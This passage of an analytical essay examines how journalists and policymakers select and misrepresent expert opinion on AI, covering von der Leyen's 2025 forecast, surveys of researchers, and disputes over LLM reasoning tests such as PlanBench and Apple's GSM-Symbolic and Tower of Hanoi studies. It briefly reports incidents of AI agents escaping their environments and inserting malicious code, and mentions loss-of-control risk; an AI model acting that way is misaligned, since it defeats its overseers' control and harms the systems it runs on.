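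The quotations may not have caused the tone. A story about a new product usually quotes its makers and would sound positive even without them, while a story about biased software quotes its critics. The outlet also matters, since 58 percent of Wall Street Journal articles were mainly positive, compared with 29 percent of Washington Post articles. About a fifth of the articles that quoted only people with a stake were mainly negative because the journalist supplied the criticism.

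Still, Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research from several countries and concludes that reporting often takes claims about what AI can do at face value. In SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the researcher Felix Simon says the same of developers' claims, and the journalism professor Marisa Porto adds that outlets rarely check later whether a product worked as described.

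However, a study described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that one US, one Dutch and one Brazilian newspaper had covered AI more critically between 2020 and 2023 than earlier work assumed. Vicsek and colleagues found more talk of disappointment than of hype. One Wall Street Journal article from 2022 reported that "researchers say it is now time to reset expectations". This scepticism may have been justified for the products then on sale, but as a forecast it would have misled readers, because ChatGPT appeared five months after the study period ended.

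### One enthusiast against one sceptic

False balance means presenting two opposing views as if the relevant specialists were evenly split when most of them hold one of the two. None of these studies measured how common it is in AI news. Barakat comes closest, observing that the experts the New York Times quoted on what a technology could do were typically industry insiders. People from universities and civil society usually appeared as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they claimed, and one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat gives no number of articles, and deciding who is presented as a sceptic takes judgement. If the pattern is real, it would make disagreement about AI look like a dispute between companies and their critics. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* do not fit easily into either group.

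The trouble with one quotation from each side is that it says almost nothing about the field. Let *p* be the share of researchers who hold a view. A reporter who phones two at random gets one from each side with probability

2p(1 − p).

Two researchers chosen at random will disagree 50 percent of the time in an evenly split field and 18 percent of the time in a field where nine out of ten agree. A reporter who keeps phoning until she has one from each side will write the same article in both cases, and she can't tell from the two interviews which case she is in. Such an article would have been fair on ESPAI's 2016 question about an intelligence explosion, but would have hidden a large majority on the AAAI survey's question about scaling.

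Pairing an enthusiast with a sceptic also leaves out people with views in between. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández found that 34 percent of the Spanish articles presented AI as a source of progress and 30 percent as a threat, while only 13 percent gave a mixed picture. Many ESPAI respondents were hopeful but still saw some risk of catastrophe, so they would be hard to present as either enthusiasts or sceptics.

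The same person can be presented as both a skeptic and an optimist. In 1969 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, published a book with Seymour Papert that proved limits on simple neural networks such as the perceptron. A year later, Life magazine presented him as the field's most extravagant optimist.

### One quotation for a whole field

In a Life article on Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Darrach wrote that he had checked this with other researchers and that all agreed such a machine would come, though many thought the timetable a little wishful and "give us 15 years" was a common remark.

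Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts back to their original sources, gives several reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of the quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context", and that nobody had demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth.

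Despite the denial, Minsky was not a cautious forecaster. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. He later said he had believed at the time that success would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so dates from 1981. He also had a reputation for being provocative. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan (2026) recalls that when he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate advised him not to use any outrageous remark that Minsky had not made three times.

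A genuine quotation can also mislead. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People still cite this as early hype. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so it is unclear whether he meant human-level intelligence.

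A survey from the same period shows that the Life forecast was far from general opinion. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the survey with six early public forecasts and finds that the surveyed scientists were apparently more pessimistic. AI Impacts notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that public statements in general tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

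Reporters could produce such a gap by choosing whom to quote, without inventing quotations. If a journalist in 1972 had phoned ten scientists chosen at random from a field with these opinions, the chance that at least one expected human-level machines within 20 years would have been 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96 percent. The chance that at least one put them more than 50 years away would have been above 99 percent, so the journalist could almost certainly have found a quotation for either headline.

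## How policymakers decide what experts believe

Politicians choose their experts much as reporters do, but politicians can turn what they hear into budgets and laws. Outsiders rarely learn whom a politician relied on, but a campaign group later obtained the European Commission's sources for a forecast that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, made on 20 May 2025.

### "Already next year"

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen argued that the European Union's next long-term budget should be more flexible. The EU had designed the current one in 2019 and 2020 and allocated 90 percent of it in advance, and she used AI as an example of how quickly such plans go out of date. At the time of the budget negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already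 next year."

Three months earlier, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris, she had said more cautiously that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. The predicted date hardly changed between the two speeches, but in the second she replaced "some" with "we". People who heard only the second speech could not tell from it that this was one view among several.

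The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Commission what the forecast was based on. Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* reports that the Commission eventually supplied quotations from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three lead companies that gain when customers and investors expect rapid progress. The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about the Commission's use of AI. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in a Commission reply to a request for documents.

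### The open letter and the Commission's reply

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports 73 initial signatories from Europe, the UK and North America. A week later there were more than 200, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) by Kris Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, who had both signed the letter. Shrishak works for the ICCL, and Birhane studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin.

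A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reprints the letter's opening. The signatories described themselves as "experts in artificial intelligence (AI) and its societal impacts" and called the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate". They dismissed the company heads' remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" that lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof". They wanted the Commission to evaluate such claims properly and seek impartial scientific evidence. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* lists their fields as cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology.

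A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in the following year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports the spokesperson's explanation that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning should not depend on forecasts made five or ten years ago. This position is reasonable but much weaker than von der Leyen's, because she had given a specific year.

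### What the surveys supported

Von der Leyen's "around 2050" was a fair summary of what researchers thought when the EU negotiated its budget. The estimate had been 2040 to 2050 in Bostrom and Müller's survey and 2061 in the first ESPAI. The match is loose, because those surveys were about when machines would do most or all human work, while von der Leyen spoke of reasoning.

However, researchers had not abandoned the later date by the time von der Leyen spoke. The most recent ESPAI results then available, from the 2023 round, gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047. She was therefore comparing researchers' past forecasts with company heads' forecasts from 2025, and presenting the difference as a change of mind. The ESPAI forecasts alone would have shown a shift of 14 years, from 2061 to 2047, instead of about 24.

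No survey supported "next year" as a central forecast. The nearest figure was ESPAI's 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. She said "approach", and a machine could approach human reasoning long before it could do every job. But she didn't say how close would count, so the statement is difficult to check.

She could have argued for a flexible budget without the forecast. The next long-term budget covers 2028 to 2034, and on ESPAI's averaged curve, the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2034 is between 10 and 50 percent. That estimate comes from thousands of researchers, and it gives a government good reason to keep some of its money unallocated.

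The signatories were right to object to the sources, because three company heads with a financial interest are a poor substitute for the research community, especially when surveys of that community exist. But "inaccurate" was a claim about the future, and they could not know in November 2025 that it was correct. No forecast of this kind, including a forecast of 2050, can meet their demand for "formal proof." As with any signed statement, the number of signatures does not show how common their view was.

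### How the dispute reached readers

The letter's opening gives no alternative date and doesn't claim a consensus. But the news aggregator Feedbagel carried saubeidl's *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, whose summary states that her timeline contradicts a scientific consensus that AI is unlikely to match human intelligence before 2050. The surveys do not show such a consensus. If researchers' averaged forecast reaches 50 percent in 2047, they consider a match slightly more likely than not by 2050. The summary's 2050 date may well have come from von der Leyen's own speech, in which case a forecast she had described as outdated was presented as a scientific finding against her.

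Her critics and supporters also overstated what she had said. A columnist for TechCentral.ie wrote that, according to her, AI "will reach human-levels of reasoning in 2026", and asked, "Superintelligent AI? Really?" The headline of Combs's article in The National also refers to her "AI comments on superintelligence", although she had not used that word in the remarks the article quotes. On the forum LessWrong, where many readers expect powerful AI soon, a post about the speech was titled *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*. One commenter suggested reading the remark as a general update "based on what experts say". Six months later, the Commission's disclosure showed that these experts were the heads of three companies.

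### Did the forecast affect policy?

Shrishak and Birhane argue that the Commission has built this kind of speculation into its plans. They quote its AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also cite an "AI first" policy, under which organisations should consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. They see the same habit in Germany, where the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, endorsed Huang and said that machines are now more intelligent than humans.

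They then note that the Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on its own generative AI tool, and that it paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. They add that the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

These costs are real, but few of them depend on the forecast. The cloud payments came before the speech. A government might want more data centres simply so that hospitals and factories can use existing AI. In Paris, von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, and most of her speech was about adoption in industry. Shrishak and Birhane show that the Commission repeated the companies' language, but they don't show that it would have spent less if it had believed the 2047 estimate.

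### The statement at the end of 2026

By December 2026, it is hard to deny that AI has approached human reasoning. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by February, and in October Conitzer found that his colleagues could hardly name a task they were sure AI would fail at in the near future. What von der Leyen actually said has held up better than the criticism that it was "inaccurate". The stronger versions in the headlines have not come true, since machines still cannot do every job that people do.

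A correct forecast can still come from a bad method. Company heads might well have predicted rapid progress whether or not it was on its way, and a prediction that someone would make in either case carries little information. Suppose that the Commission had started from a 10 percent chance that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Suppose also that company heads would say "next year" with a probability of 90 percent if this was true and 60 percent if it was false. After hearing them, the Commission should have raised its estimate only to

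(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14.

A panel with nothing to sell might have a 60 percent chance of saying "next year" if that was true and a 10 percent chance if it was false. The same words from that panel would have justified an estimate of 40 percent. These numbers are invented. Company heads do have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems before outsiders, but the public cannot tell which part of a forecast comes from that knowledge and which from salesmanship.

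### Company heads as experts on slowing down

In her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen again relied on company heads, this time as a reason for caution. She said that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on AI that improves itself. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as adding: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a different wording, in which the developers "are of the opinion that this is so". Only the first wording suggests that the matter is settled.

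The company heads disagreed about a slowdown. Stanciuc reports that Amodei had called for one on 12 September, and that Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against it the day before von der Leyen spoke, saying that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that she was unhappy to hear Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale".

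The objection about profit is harder to apply here than in 2025. A company that asks for limits on its own work seems to be speaking against its interests, although a company in the lead may benefit when everyone has to slow down. Von der Leyen also cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. Anyone can investigate such incidents without having to trust a chief executive.

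The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises to bring the main AI companies together to discuss how Europe can support their efforts "to pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase. Stanciuc notes that von der Leyen gave no date and named no companies. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface warned that the ability to evaluate AI systems grows with experience at the frontier, so Europe needs technical depth of its own. Without it, the Commission would have to take the companies' word for what their systems can do.

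### The advice the Commission could have used

The Commission had independent advisers. VOV World's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI* reports that von der Leyen herself had called for an expert body on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). acatech's *We need a new European institute for AI in science* (2024) reports that scientists nominated by Europe's academies advised the Commission on the use of AI in research in April 2024. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) invited independent experts to help it apply the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but that panel came too late for the budget speech, and its main task is enforcement rather than forecasting.

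The most relevant source, the first *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025, four months before the budget speech. It summarised the disagreement that von der Leyen left out.

The International AI Safety Report sometimes described a "broad consensus" about present systems, for example that the AI of the time was not capable of escaping human control. On future systems, it reported that some experts considered a loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Describing each position helps keep readers from mistaking one camp for the whole field. It also kept Yoshua Bengio, the chair and a prominent member of one camp, from speaking for the others, since he was bound by the same text.

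The weakness of this method is that "some" could mean three of the hundred experts or sixty, and a minister deciding how much to spend would want to know which. The IPCC partly solves this problem by using a fixed scale for probabilities, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent, and by separately rating how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. Readers can therefore distinguish a confident estimate of 50 percent from a guess.

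It may be too early to copy climate science's probability scale for AI. Climate scientists can base a probability on many models and a long record of measurements, but nothing comparable exists for a loss of control over AI. A probability chosen by a committee could therefore seem better supported than it is.

Reports on expert opinion can also go out of date quickly. The contributors finished the first edition in early December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI announced test results for a much stronger reasoning model, so Bengio added a note about them. His team has since published shorter updates between editions. A politician giving a speech about uncertainty in May 2025 could thus have used the report to explain both that experts disagreed and that recent results had favoured those who expected fast progress.

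### When the experts are policy people

Some organizations survey policymakers' own colleagues about AI. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, and the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed its 350 foreign policy experts. These people know things that machine-learning researchers usually don't, such as how a ministry buys software, how a rival state might react to a new weapon, or how long it takes to negotiate a treaty.

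Some of the people policymakers quote on AI have no special knowledge of what AI systems will be able to do. Many of them learn about this from news reports and official briefings, as politicians do. A minister who quotes them may be mistaking a repetition of her own sources for independent confirmation.

Small samples also make survey results less certain. If the 111 practitioners were a random sample, the margin of error on an even split would be about 9 points either way, and for the 350 it would be about 5. So a result of 55 percent among the practitioners would not show that a majority of their profession agreed. The true uncertainty is larger because think tanks tend to survey people they can reach rather than a random sample.

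### Should uncertain probabilities guide policy?

Even a perfect survey of the right people would not settle how a government should use their estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such estimates at all.

They argue that a probability deserves attention only if there is a good reason behind it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of millions of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past events for human extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physical laws, but no such theory exists for AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement. A government that asks citizens to accept burdensome restrictions owes them reasons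 they can examine, and an expert's feeling that the risk is 10 percent doesn't provide one.

A good forecasting record does not solve this, because the usual scores barely penalize exaggerating rare risks. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000 overstates the risk a hundredfold, but loses only about 0.0001 points per question on average. Someone who says 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent loses 0.01, about a hundred times as much. So a superforecaster could have an excellent record on elections and wars and still be far off about extinction.

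Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate could justify.

In May 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave a partly sympathetic answer in *Science and speculation*. No estimate of extinction risk meets her standard for a scientific consensus. But in her example of global warming, scientists took about eighty years to agree, and a government might not want to wait that long. AI is developing much faster than the climate is changing, so a consensus could come too late to inform policy.

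The two positions are closer than they sound, because many decisions come out the same whichever estimate is right. A precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > c,

where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *c* the cost of the precaution. Let the loss be 1,000 units and let the precaution remove a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the probability at 0.4 percent should be willing to pay up to 0.4 units, and someone who puts it at 5 percent up to 5 units. Both would accept a precaution that costs 0.2 and reject one that costs 10. They disagree only about those that cost between 0.4 and 5.

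Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for cheap precautions, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents. It doesn't help with expensive ones, where a government has to judge how likely the risk is, even if it never writes down a number. Refusing to slow AI development, for example, is right only if the risk is low enough. Grace's reply to critics of ESPAI applies here too, since a government that rejects researchers' guesses will usually act on someone else's. In May 2025, the Commission acted on guesses by Amodei, Huang and Altman.

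The flexible budget von der Leyen was asking for that day would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because a reserve of unallocated money is useful whether AI overtakes people in 2026 or 2061. It is also useful in emergencies unrelated to AI, such as floods.

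## "AI cannot reason" against the evidence

In 2025 the European Commission relied on company heads who expected AI to approach human reasoning within a year. Several well-known scientists had been telling the public that AI could not reason at all. The scientists' claims are dated, so each can be compared with what researchers believed and what tests showed at the time.

### How divided language researchers were

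In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine could never learn some simple facts from text alone. His example was that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun thought no text in the world explained this, so even "GPT-5000" would not know it. By the spring of 2023 language models could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object. This refutes his example but not quite the principle, because by then his own explanation was on the internet for models to learn from.

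Other researchers were split on whether a model could learn to understand language from text alone. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey run by Julian Michael and colleagues in May and June 2022, asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Fifty-one percent of those who took a side agreed. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two recent papers in the field, about 5 percent of those eligible.

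Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. On understanding, the average guess was 49 percent, so respondents knew that the field was divided. On scaling, they guessed that 47 percent would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. A journalist who asked researchers what their colleagues thought would have concluded that this belief was nearly three times as common as it was. The few respondents who were "completely confident" in their guesses missed by 21 points on average, slightly more than any other group.

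Even the 51 percent is uncertain. People in the United States made up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main association. They were also more likely to agree, at 61 percent compared with 31 percent in Europe. The overall figure implies that about 37 percent of respondents outside the United States agreed, so if Americans had made up 35 percent of the sample, total agreement would have been about 45 percent. The statement was also about what some model could do one day, and the survey left "understand" undefined, so a respondent could agree and still think the models of 2022 understood nothing.

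### "Cannot" in the New York Times

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published on 8 March 2023, nine months after the survey, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote as though the matter were settled. Citing what "we know from the science of linguistics and the philosophy of knowledge", Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that real understanding "has not and will not — and, we submit, cannot — occur" while programs like ChatGPT dominate AI. Michael and colleagues did not survey linguists and philosophers, but the essay cites no survey of them either, and half of the researchers who worked most closely with such programs disagreed.

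In this case, the press softened the claim from impossible to doubtful. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that the technology "might never be capable" of original and thoughtful discussion.

Most of the essay concerns how the programs work, but Chomsky and colleagues also made a testable prediction. They wrote that such a program "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that nobody can reason with him. The essay reprints a long conversation with ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable, but it doesn't show anyone asking ChatGPT about this sentence. Today's chatbots interpret the sentence correctly.

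They said the programs' deepest flaw was that the programs could not say what is not the case, or what could not be the case. Machine learning systems, they wrote, are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". This claim is more interesting than the example about John, because mathematicians make that distinction whenever they prove or disprove a conjecture.

### Planning with blocks

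Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a narrower claim and tested it for years. In 2022 his group built PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. In the best-known ones, called Blocksworld, the model must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared this large reasoning model (LRM) with ordinary large language models (LLMs).

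The best ordinary model solved 62.6 percent of 600 short problems, which suggests that it could plan, but unreliably. A second test is better evidence for the paper's title. The researchers reworded the same problems without changing their logic, and no ordinary model solved even 5 percent. Even when told how to translate the words back, GPT-4 solved only 10 percent. People who understood the original problems would have found the reworded ones tedious, but not much harder.

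An early version of o1 solved 97.8 percent of the short problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. With completely random strings in place of the words, it solved 37.3 percent. It solved 23.6 percent of 110 longer problems, which needed at least 20 moves. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as impossible and gave a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54. A conventional planning program solved every solvable problem, in about a quarter of a second each. The model took 40 seconds on an ordinary short problem, and 100 of these problems cost $42.

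Kambhampati's group said that ordinary models retrieve approximate answers from what they have seen, and that o1 was "fundamentally different in nature". On that classification, o1's success did not refute the claim about ordinary models. The group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), reported significant improvements with o1 but objected that it was expensive and did not guarantee a correct plan. The group could provide that guarantee by pairing the model with a separate program that checked each plan and rejected the bad ones.

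Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, regarded reasoning models as another attempt to rescue LLMs. Their successes therefore weaken his position much more than Kambhampati's, although the press often groups the two critics together.

### Apple's kiwis

In October 2024, a month after o1 came out, researchers at Apple published a study of how well language models do school arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) started from GSM8K, a popular test of word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Because the questions had been public for years, models could have seen them in training. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions, and gave the tests to 25 models. For 21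 of the models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the model's scores on the new tests, as one would expect if it had seen the originals.

The team then made the questions harder by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs less per minute after the first ten minutes and less again after 25, and a large enough bill gets a discount. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

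| Percentage of correct answers | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (a small model from Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data. The evidence that the models were unreliable is strong. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points when irrelevant clauses were added to the questions, such as a remark that some of the kiwis being counted were small. That drop is far too large to be chance, and most schoolchildren would know to count the small kiwis. The evidence that the method behind LLMs cannot produce reasoning is weaker, because the effect shrank as the models improved.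 The newest OpenAI model tested answered more than three quarters of the altered questions correctly.

Some of the added clauses are also less clearly irrelevant than the one about the kiwis. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins". Apple's answer ignores the donation. Both OpenAI models subtracted the donated food, and a careful person might have wondered whether to do the same.

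The statistics caused a separate dispute, which concerned the variation between the 50 tests. The worst and best scores of one model, Gemma2-9B, were more than 12 points apart, although only the names and numbers had changed. But a model that has an 80 percent chance on every question will not score exactly 80 each time. The standard deviation on 100 questions is

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points,

and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically lie about 18 points apart. Gemma2-9B, which averaged 79 percent, varied less than that. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued on similar grounds that several of Apple's findings were not statistically significant.

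The Apple team accepted in a revised version that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They replied that somebody who really understands a question gets it right every time, whatever names appear in it, rather than having an 80 percent chance of getting it right. That fairly describes an ideal reasoner, but they also conceded that people make occasional slips, so a little variation can't prove that a system does not reason.

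Marcus concluded that neural networks need help from older techniques. In *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, he wrote that symbol manipulation, which works with abstract variables as algebra does, "must be part of the mix". Many researchers agreed. In the 2022 survey, 51 percent thought that designs supplied by experts, such as symbolic systems, would be necessary for some important problems. A majority in the later AAAI survey expected at least half of any future human-level reasoning to be due to symbolic techniques.

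### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, some of the same Apple researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles were a river crossing, a row of checkers that must swap sides, and Blocksworld. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times, and a program checked every move.

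The team compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, the versions without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both scored close to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well under their token limits.

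Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but cautioned that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and that they could not see inside most of the models. They also noted that a problem that is hard for a computer scientist need not be hard for a model that has seen many examples of it. A model could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but fail a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspected that larger river-crossing puzzles were rare on the web.

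### How many moves a model can print

The Tower of Hanoi provoked most of the argument. To move a tower of *n* disks, you first move the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then move the largest disk, and then put the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write down one move. Apple had allowed 64,000 tokens.

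| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the answer | Fits within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Barely |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

A model given 15 disks therefore could not have printed the answer even if it had computed every move. Apple had counted such cases as failures, and it removed all towers of more than 12 disks from its revised version.

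The limit does not explain why the models collapsed on smaller towers of seven or eight disks, because an eight-disk answer takes up a twenty-fifth of the space allowed. Shojaee and colleagues also replied that the first wrong move usually came early, after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. Lawsen accepted in his revision that the collapse came well before the limit.

Marcus read Apple's graph as showing that Claude scored a little under 80 percent on seven disks and almost nothing on eight. Ordinary slips adding up over a longer list of moves would not cause so large a drop, so something else must have changed between the two sizes. A solution for eight disks consists of two solutions for seven disks with a single move between them. If a model gets seven disks right 80 percent of the time and its slips are equally likely throughout, it should get eight right about 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent,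 of the time.

Sean Goedecke, whose objection Dubach summarises in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, thought the models had given up on working through the steps. In his own tests, they rejected hundreds of steps as too many early on and looked for a shortcut. This would explain why they also wrote less. It doesn't explain the early wrong moves as well, unless a model that has given up on the steps still writes out a list of moves. Neither side ran an experiment to test whether the models were unable to carry out 255 steps or could have done so but didn't.

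Apple's most striking finding was that models did no better when the prompt contained the method for solving the puzzle. This is less damning than it sounds, because the method for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and the models probably knew it already. Apple answered this objection by repeating the experiment with the checkers puzzle, but the method it supplied was a search, in which the solver tries possible moves and backs up after a dead end. Following it by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself.

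### A joke with some good points

Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and was not an AI researcher, published his reply within days of Apple's paper and credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His best point was that the river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers when the boat holds three, yet Apple had marked the models down for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles, but replied that the models already failed at three pairs, which do have a solution. That reply seems right to the extent that the collapse was real, though Apple should have noticed that some of its puzzles could not be solved.

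Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he acknowledged that he had run too few trials for a proper statistical test. The program is also a standard exercise for computer science students, so a model could have memorized it. Apple objected to such tests, comparing them to using a calculator in an exam on integration by hand.

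According to The Decoder, Lawsen meant the reply as a joke and found it "kind of scary" when it went viral. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him saying he realized what he had done when a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about as good. The first version of the reply contained a mistaken token calculation, which he corrected.

The news site VentureBeat nevertheless covered it as a serious paper that had found the Apple experiments fundamentally flawed. Hongsup Shin (2025), who wrote up a discussion of the Apple study for a machine learning journal club in Austin, mistook the joke paper for research by Anthropic and published a correction on 26 November, more than five months after it appeared. Enthusiasts cited it as a refutation of the Apple study, while Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden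 joke". His description was accurate, but some of the river crossing puzzles in the Apple study were still impossible to solve.

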